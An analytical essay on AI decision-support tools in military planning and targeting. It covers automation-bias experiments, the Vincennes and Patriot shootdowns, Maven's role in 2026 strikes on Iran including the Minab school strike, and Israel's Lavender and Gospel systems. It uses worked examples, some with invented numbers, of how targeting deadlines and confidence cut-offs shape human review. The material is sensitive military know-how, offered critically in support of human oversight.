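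Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the result "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that when many headquarters depend on similar systems, the force may lose the differences of outlook that help somebody notice a deception or a surprise, but they present no measurements of this effect. An enemy who obtained a similar model could also use it to predict the brigade's choices. Suppose the brigade's software recommends the northern site eight times out of ten, and the brigade follows its advice. An enemy who puts the same problem to his own copy and sends his reserves north will be in the right place eight times out of ten, compared with a third of the time if the brigade chose among the three sites at random.

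### A trial that would measure variety

The Air Force could study these questions at Nellis, where it already has crews, scenarios and competing tools. The problems should allow several kinds of answer, including some that use less force than the order seems to invite. At least one should depend on an important factor that none of the documents mentions, such as Taiwan in the War College exercise. Some crews would plan without software and others with it, and the software would also produce plans by itself. All would get the same documents, in the form a real headquarters would receive them, and the same amount of time, except for one more group of crews. That group should plan without software but with several extra hours, to test advocates' claim that people miss plans for lack of time.

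Experienced planners who don't know where each plan came from would throw out the unworkable ones and sort the rest by main idea. A different aircraft or starting hour would count as a new idea only if the enemy had to respond to it differently. The organisers would then count the workable ideas that reached the commander's screen. They would also have to keep language models away from the unaided crews. They would need to run each problem with several crews and several companies' models to see which group repeats itself more.

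The tools and the crews should save every plan they discard, along with the rule that removed it. Playing a sample of these plans against a human opponent would not prove what would have happened in a real battle, but it would give an estimate of how often a discarded plan was better than those the commander saw. Talbert can only illustrate this loss. Advocates could make their case by showing that crews with software regularly give the commander workable ideas that no unaided crew found, even with the extra hours, but not by citing another large count of plans.

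## Whether officers defer to machine advice or resist it

Even a varied set of plans does little good if the commander always takes the one the software recommends, or never does. Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice, while algorithm aversion is rejecting that advice more than its accuracy warrants. Critics of military software mostly worry about automation bias. Experiments have so far found less of it than critics feared, but they tested decisions much simpler than a commander's.

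### Telling the two errors apart

Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so relying on a machine isn't in itself a sign of bias. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick while the catapult fires. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

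Suppose an intelligence officer at the river has to say whether a shape in the wood is a rocket launcher. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the software is right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 such cases they will disagree about 360 times. The software will be right in 255 of those cases and the officer in 105. She should therefore change her answer whenever the software disagrees with her, even though she will then be wrong in those 105 cases. If the software were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be right in 180 of the disagreements and she would be right in 280, so she would do better to ignore it.

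A wrong answer copied from a machine therefore doesn't prove automation bias. Researchers have to look at many decisions and know how often the advice was right. They also need to know what people would have answered without it, because someone who agrees with the machine may have reached the same conclusion alone. In the usual experiment, participants answer first, then see the advice, and then keep or change their answer. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible results:

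| | The person changes the answer | The person keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

A good experiment also gives some participants the same advice from a human. Someone who ignores everybody isn't averse to algorithms in particular.

### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

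The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice and were told that their team couldn't reach them.

People with the least background in AI, meaning knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it, were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern from research showing that beginners often become overconfident once they have learned the basics of a subject. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a staff that has just had a short introduction to a planning tool may be worse at judging when to trust it than a staff that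 has had none.

The evidence for the upper end of the curve is weaker. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, and those questions made up a fifth of the background score. Many people with high scores had presumably used AI or read about it without knowing much about how it works.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft. After allowing for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4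 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the survey group.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The public also identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. But a gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill probably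 isn't the whole explanation. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that was right or wrong at random, the AI should have contradicted the first answer in about half the trials in which it gave advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice and about 262 contradictions.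 The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer was counted as averse.

A rough reconstruction gives a more favourable picture of the cadets. Suppose half the advice in the 516 trials was right, and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. The AI would then have corrected a cadet's mistake about 59 times, and the cadets would have accepted about 29 of those corrections. It would have wrongly contradicted them about 199 times, and they would have given way 20 times. On these assumptions, the cadets accepted about half of the valid corrections but only a tenth of the bad advice, so they could often tell the two apart.

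The cadets' reluctance to change their answers may also have had little to do with algorithms. They were about as slow to change their minds for a human analyst, and Kahn and colleagues concede that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

### Soldiers decide whether to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, used a more realistic system and found a clearer preference for human advice. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech replicated the interface and functions of a military targeting system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely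 to cause a lot of collateral damage.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, although legal and ethical writers often assume that officers will approve machine recommendations without scrutiny. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. His summary and the abstract give the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to judge how much the preference would matter in practice.

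"Aversion" also means something different here than in the aircraft test. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so researchers can mark an answer wrong. Whether a strike justifies the expected civilian deaths is a matter of judgement, and the Israeli study compares how officers respond to two sources of information. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70 per cent of the same strikes when software proposes them. They trust the software less than the analysts, but if only half the strikes were justified, they would be approving too many from both. The study is evidence against the idea that officers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it does not show whether they check its proposals well enough.

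Press accounts of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, seem to contradict the experiment. A reader on Schneier on Security pointed out that the paper itself cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's proposals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, senior officers made the important decision to trust the software when they set those levels, and an experiment on individual operators would not measure that decision.

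For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly soldiers. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision.

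Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes. The sample was also small enough for the study to miss a moderate effect. In any case, the gunners could see the person they were judging, which a brigade commander looking at a map symbol for something 40 kilometres away usually can't.

The evidence on senior officers concerns their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and varied the features of the AI systems they assessed. The officers put more trust in systems for non-lethal purposes, in systems with greater precision and some human control, and in those under international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But officers who carefully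 assess a described system may still be less careful when they use one that saves them time.

### A flawed plan at the War College

A planning team at the Army War College came closer to what the critics fear. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which run Army operations across a region, played a wargame set in the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan, the assistant from the Taiwan exercise, for solutions. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but took no account of limited resources.

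According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the players realised this only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team put off the changes it needed and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the delay to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal seen even after reasons to leave it appear. They also see automation bias in it. The two can occur together, but a human's proposal can anchor people too. If a colonel opens a meeting with "I like the northern site", the staff may stick to that idea just as firmly. To find out how much the software contributed, the organisers would have needed to have a respected officer give the same flawed plan to another team. Wilcox and Metcalf mention no such team, and they call their evidence anecdotal.

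The half-hour delay doesn't show much by itself, because people often take a while to find the flaw in a plausible draft. The officer's remark is better evidence, because he appealed to the machine's approval even after the team knew that it lacked the resources. That is a clear case of automation bias, but it involved one officer on one afternoon.

The wargame also differed from the aircraft experiment in when people saw the machine's advice. Participants in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so anchoring would have favoured their own answers. The War College team asked for the machine's plan early and used it as their starting point. This may explain part of the difference between the results. Planning software often produces a draft for people to review, as in the wargame, so an experiment that makes everyone answer first may underestimate how much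 officers will defer to the software.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot crews

Accounts of automation bias and algorithm aversion often include two disasters in which American forces shot down the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as an example of harm caused by algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

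Newspaper reports of the Navy's investigation describe a different mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the investigators found that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing along a civilian route at a modest speed, but the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter, perhaps to attack the ship.

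The first official account contained similar errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation found it was climbing, at between 400 and 475.

If the crew misread the data, they didn't knowingly overrule the machine. The Pentagon's response also suggests that the crew had trouble reading the displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that show critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. That change would make little sense if the crew had read the displays correctly and disbelieved them. The Vincennes is therefore a doubtful example of algorithm aversion,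 but it does show that correct data may not help a crew under attack if they can't interpret it in time.

The Patriot missile crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people, are a better example of automation bias, because they relied on an automated system that had misclassified the aircraft. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents. But trust in the machine was only part of the cause, and Horowitz and Kahn also cite failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

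The crews were therefore following their organisation's habits as well as a machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that if an army's procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of that excess trust lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures. Measuring automation bias one person at a time can miss this cause, because a soldier could do well in the aircraft test and still have orders to accept the machine's answer.

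### What the experiments leave out

Most of the direct tests of behaviour used people with no command experience. The West Point cadets and the Australian trainees were students, and the larger survey used civilians. The Israeli participants were military personnel, but they judged proposed strikes rather than drawing up or comparing plans for a whole operation. In every test, each decision was a choice between two answers, whereas a commander who rejects the plan for a night crossing has to find another.

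The time pressure was also of a limited kind. The cadets had only seven seconds to look at an aircraft, but they typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. They weren't tired or under fire, no superior was waiting for an answer, and their mistakes had no consequences for them.

The tests also couldn't show what happens after months of use. Reliable automation can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, so people had little chance to develop trust in it.

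Suppose a planning tool makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of its recommendations, and an officer needs six minutes to check one. Her first 50 checks will take five hours, and there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that she will find no serious mistakes in them. If her commander wants the next plan, she will be tempted to check less. On most days this will do no harm, and each such day will make the checks seem less necessary.

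Repeated use can also have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn point to research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even if it was normally highly reliable. If an officer's first serious plan from the software sends a battalion to a bridge that no longer exists, the officer may refuse to use it again. Existing experiments don't show which reaction is more common in a headquarters, and the answer may depend on how early the tool makes its first bad mistake.

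### Testing for an option that never appears

All these experiments showed people what they had to judge. The cadets saw an aircraft, the Israeli personnel saw a proposed strike and the Australian trainees saw a person. Because the experiments tested how people respond to visible advice, they can't measure Talbert's triage trap, in which the best option may never appear on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The aircraft experiment covered only commission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. A test of omission would help but might not be enough. If an engine is overheating and the alarm fails, an alert pilot can still see the temperature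 gauge. A commander may have no comparable way to see a plan that the software has discarded.

Suppose a commander works through ten planning problems. In eight of them, the software's list includes the best plan, but in the other two the software has discarded it. She accepts every good recommendation and rejects every bad one. An experiment like those above would record no automation bias and no algorithm aversion, yet she would have missed the best plan twice. To find those plans, she would have had to suspect that the lists were incomplete and look beyond them.

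Researchers could test whether officers do this by planting a good option and controlling who sees it. In the river example, every team of staff officers would receive the same maps, orders and reports, including a scout's report that the southern ford is dry. Experienced commanders would have agreed beforehand that the southern crossing is the best plan. The researchers would then assign each team at random to one of five versions. The results here are invented:

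| What the team receives | Teams that cross in the south |
|---|---|
| No list of plans | 45% |
| Software's list of all three crossings, unranked | 70% |
| The same list, with the south ranked last | 50% |
| Software's list without the southern crossing | 10% |
| The same incomplete list, from a named staff officer | 15% |

With these results, the drop from 70 to 50 per cent would measure how far teams defer to a bad ranking of plans they can see. The difference between 45 and 10 per cent would measure the harm of an incomplete list compared with no list, the loss that Talbert describes. The last two rows would show whether officers trust an incomplete list from software more than one from a colleague.

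The teams should use the software for several weeks before they reach the planted problem, and its lists should be good for most of that time. For some problems, the software should remove only bad plans from its list. Otherwise, a team that rejects every list would look wise, although it would waste hours in a real headquarters. The researchers should record whether anyone asks what the software left out, how long that takes, and whether teams ask less often over the weeks.

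About 25 teams per version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 45 to 10 per cent, and a staff college could probably find 125 small teams among its students. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 15 would take nearly 700 teams in each of the two versions. A trial of practical size could therefore show whether incomplete lists do serious harm, but probably not whether a machine's incomplete list does slightly more harm than a colleague's.

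## Whether faster planning leaves time for judgement

An officer who suspects that a list of plans is incomplete needs time to look for the missing ones. Supporters of planning software expect it to provide that time by doing the calculations and paperwork, so that the commander and staff can spend the saved hours understanding the problem and arguing about risk. Sceptics expect those hours to go into more decisions, because a headquarters that can prepare a target in minutes will soon have orders to prepare more.

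### Where the saved hours go

Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day on targets, which gives them 100 hours between them. Each target takes 4.5 hours of preparation and half an hour of judgement, in which someone asks whether to strike it at all and what could go wrong. The team gets through 20 targets a day. Software then cuts the preparation to half an hour. If H is the total number of working hours, N the number of targets and s the hours of preparation for each, the time left to judge each target is:

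t = H/N − s

| Targets a day | Preparation for each | Judgement for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20, without software | 4.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20, with software | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 100, with software | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 150, with software | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

The officers gain time to think as long as their workload grows less than fivefold. If it grows more than that, they have less time for each target than before, even if the software works as promised. Although the software determines how fast they can plan, a commander or a government decides how many targets they must handle.

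A headquarters can also use the time saved to decide later. In the air tasking cycle, for example, allocating aircraft 12 hours faster could let planners close the target list 24 hours before the day of flying instead of 36. They would spend the same time judging the same number of targets, but with more recent reports. If a launcher has an even chance of moving in any 24 hours, the chance that it is still there when flying begins would rise from 35 to 50 per cent.

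The best example of saved time going to deliberation is still the exercise at Fort Polk, where the three captains believed that their brigade gained hours for thinking. But an exercise presumably gives a brigade a fixed number of missions, so faster preparation almost certainly frees some time. In a war, superiors can assign more missions as soon as they see that the staff has hours to spare.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

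The XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, which shows a large saving in labour but is much weaker evidence about time for judgement. If each person works ten hours, 2,000 people have 20,000 hours between them and 20 people have 200. Even if software did everything else, the smaller team would have at most 200 hours for judgement. That is less than in 2003 if judgement then took 5 per cent of the total, or 1,000 hours, but twice as much if it took half a per cent, or 100 hours. Whether the corps gained or lost time for judgement therefore depends on how many of the 2,000 were making judgements rather than collecting, copying and passing on information.

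Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who admire what the corps achieved, warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply. Guns run out sooner only if they fire more, so they expect at least part of the time saved to go into more strikes. That can be a good use of the time, because a corps that destroys the enemy's artillery sooner may lose fewer of its own soldiers.

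Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that more strikes can be a problem even when officers review each one properly. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require an army to attack them all, and armies have often left some alone because they lacked the capacity to strike them. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day, a rate of more than 18,000 a year. Staff who can strike nearly every target may stop asking which ones are worth striking, a question that limited capacity forces them to consider.

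Shereshevsky says this argument is based on theory, not measurements. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems, or would keep attacking as many targets as people could find.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, attributes that pace partly to AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley said that Maven matched units to targets and generated courses of action for the strikes.

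Accounts of what language models did are less consistent. Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

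The number of strikes in a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If one person approved all 1,000 targets during the 24 hours of the strikes, they would have an average of 1.44 minutes for each, and ten people sharing the work would have 14.4. But a headquarters can prepare and approve a fixed target, such as a barracks, days or months ahead.

Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarises a Bloomberg News investigation, reports that the US military reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days. Before the war, staffs had weeks or months for such work. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from several hours to a few minutes.

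The published pace of 1,000 targets in "a few days" is compatible with careful review and with hardly any, depending on the number of reviewers. Suppose "a few days" means four, and reviewers worked 12 hours a day. An invented team of ten would have had 480 hours, or nearly 29 minutes per target, while a team of 50 would have had 2.4 hours per target. The targets also went through several stages, involving intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders. If ten people had to cover all five stages, each stage would get less than six minutes per target.

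### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children.

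The Pentagon has published no findings on the cause of the strike. In mid-October 2026 an official said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although other officials said it had been all but complete for several months. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials. Many of the news reports also repeat interviews by Bloomberg and CNN, so there are fewer independent sources than articles. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has denied this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

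The sources agree most closely about the data. Within two weeks of the strike, two people told Reuters (2026) that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence, and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence divided the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A commercial picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

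American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery from about 2019 should have shown walls that were complete by 2017, so perhaps the picture was too coarse or nobody recognised what it showed.

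Much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Anadolu news agency's summary of CNN's reporting. Analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening sites before those of fixed sites. The base beside the school belonged to the Guards' navy, and The New York Times notes that American defence intelligence had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

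Suppose that 1 per cent of fixed military sites change their use each year. After ten years without an update, about 96 records in a list of 1,000 would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Finding them would require checking all 1,000. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours, or a little over four 12-hour days for ten analysts.

Haste seems to have reduced how much targets were checked. The targeting platform contained alerts that records needed verifying again, but senior commanders went ahead without verifying them. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. On these accounts, people imposed the deadline, and Maven made it possible to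 produce a list of that size in time.

Software's role in the error itself is more disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame old data that people had maintained. The officials in the Los Angeles Times' account include overreliance on AI among the causes, along with the gaps in the data, the shortage of time and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. In the most specific version of this charge, Berliner Zeitung reports that some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

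Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. It has since added functions that recheck intelligence and flag possible reasons not to strike a target. The officials and the company could both be right, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

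If both sets of reports are accurate, officers ignored warnings from one system while counting on another for warnings it didn't give. The first mistake is nearly the reverse of automation bias, but in both cases officers saved the time a fresh check would have taken.

More time with the same file might not have helped. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless they compared old pictures with current ones. Extra time would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to get a new picture or the analysts' note from 2019, neither of which was in the file.

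The Pentagon cut most of the staff who checked targets for risks to civilians while software was increasing the number of targets a headquarters could prepare. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme from 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later restored a handful of posts. Working four 12-hour days, ten people could spend nearly 29 minutes on each of 1,000 sites, while one person could spend less than three. The Los Angeles Times reports that the civilian-protection units never reviewed the school.

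Minab is therefore evidence that commanders may use the time they save to strike more targets on a shorter schedule. It is much weaker evidence that software caused the error. Lawfare argues that the fault lies in how the Defense Department selects targets, whether or not AI is involved. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven. To judge the software's effect, we would need to know what the same commanders would have done without it under the same deadline. They might have struck 300 targets and not the school, or 1,000 targets with even less checking.

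The strike was in the background of a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A headquarters can check whether the title's warning applies by comparing how fast its software delivers targets with how fast its staff can confirm them. If confirming a target takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts can confirm 240 a day. If the software delivers 400, either 160 have to wait or the reviewers have to cut each check to 18 minutes, and the approvals on file will look the same as if they had taken 30.

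### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Accounts of the Israeli campaign in Gaza raise the same question about approvals. Two systems have received most of the attention: Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. With both, a person decides whether to approve an attack. Outsiders have little direct evidence of how either system works in practice. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the published material in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* and caution that, without privileged access, it is difficult to identify what such a system did in any particular attack.

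The reports of 20-second approvals for Lavender's proposals rely on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools that help analysts combine intelligence.

Large numbers of targets don't necessarily force officers to review each one in 20 seconds, a pace at which one officer could approve 180 proposals an hour. At Shereshevsky's figure of 50 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 25 hours of work, which four officers could do in eight-hour shifts. An army that can build such a system could presumably assign four officers to review its targets, so if reviews last 20 seconds, it is more likely because someone decided that was enough.

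Kahn and colleagues, who doubt the 20-second accounts because of later reporting, also trace the problem to a decision made higher up about which confidence levels to accept.

The software gives each person a score, and only those who score above a cut-off, called the confidence level, go on the list. In an example with invented numbers, 400 people score above 0.9, and 40 of them (10 per cent) are not militants. A commander then lowers the cut-off to 0.7, which adds 1,100 people, of whom 275 (25 per cent) are not militants. The list now has 1,500 names, including 315 people who are not militants.

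The lower cut-off also reduces the time for reviewing each name. If the reviewers have 200 hours, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 400 names but only eight minutes on each of 1,500. Without looking at any names, the commander has roughly doubled the share of mistakes and removed most of the time for finding them.

The two accounts of Lavender could both be partly true, since operators may hurry because their superiors have told them the list is good enough. If operators skipped their checks, the remedy is more time or closer supervision. If commanders accepted too many errors, someone has to question the cut-off, and reviewing each name more slowly would help only where reviewers had evidence the software lacked.

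### Decisions that have to take seconds

Some decisions leave too little time for careful judgement. If radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre a second, it will arrive in a minute. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has four seconds for each. For this reason, air-defence systems have had automatic modes for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the American Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once their operators switched that mode on. Israel's Iron Dome also has a fully automatic mode.

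Even here, people can exercise judgement earlier. Officers can take days to decide where to put the battery, which air corridors to exclude, and under what conditions a crew may switch to automatic. But they can't reconsider those decisions while the missile is in the air.

A building allows much more time. The chance that it will leave while somebody checks it is zero, whereas a rocket launcher may drive off. Let p be the chance that a check reveals a mistake, L the harm that the check would then prevent, q the chance that a genuine target escapes during the check, and V the value of hitting it. The check is worth making if:

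p × L > (1 − p) × q × V

Suppose a commander sets V at 10 and L at 200, and 2 per cent of such targets are mistakes. The left side is 0.02 × 200 = 4. For a launcher with a 30 per cent chance of escaping, the right side is 0.98 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.94, so the commander should check. If the chance of escape is 50 per cent, the right side is 4.9, and it is better to fire. But if the record is so old that 10 per cent of such targets are mistakes, the left side rises to 20 and the commander should check in both cases. A fixed building cannot escape, so q is 0 and a check is worthwhile if it could reveal a mistake and has no other drawback.

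Fixed targets can be urgent on the first day of a war. Once the bombing starts, officers leave their headquarters and crews move equipment out of the depots, so an attacker who waits may destroy empty buildings. For such sites, q is more than zero. But the side that starts a war usually picks the date, so it can begin its checks earlier. The record of the base at Minab had been out of date for about a decade, and nothing the Iranians did required the Americans to clear it within a few days.

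Admiral Cooper has written that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". That speed may decide whether people survive a missile attack, but for a list of fixed buildings it matters mainly if someone uses the hours it saves. Even if modern war is generally fast, not every target on a list necessarily needs a fast decision. A headquarters could ask whether each target's deadline comes from the enemy's actions or from its own schedule.

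### What a headquarters could learn from its own logs

Armed forces could find out where the saved time goes without another exercise, because planning software can record when a recommendation appears, when somebody opens it, and when that person approves or rejects it. Time on the screen is an imperfect measure, since an officer may leave a file open while doing something else. The log should therefore also show what the reviewer looked at, how old the newest evidence was, how many other targets were waiting, and who dismissed any alerts. At Minab, it would help to know whether anyone opened a current picture of the site.

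Rejection rates are also informative, but they are easy to misread. Suppose reviewers reject 5 per cent of recommendations on quiet days and 0.5 per cent on busy ones. The software may have done better on the busy days, or the reviewers may have checked less. To find out, a second team could re-examine a random sample of 200 targets approved on busy days, this time without time pressure. The team should find about nine bad recommendations that the reviewers missed if the true rate was still 5 per cent, and very few if the software had improved.

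The third useful record is how often the staff adds an alternative the software didn't generate, including waiting or leaving the target alone, and how often the commander chooses it. If officers are using the saved hours to think, they should add more alternatives per decision than they did before they had the software, or at least reject plans for reasons the software didn't account for. If they add almost none, the software is in practice supplying nearly all the options, even if the meetings are long.

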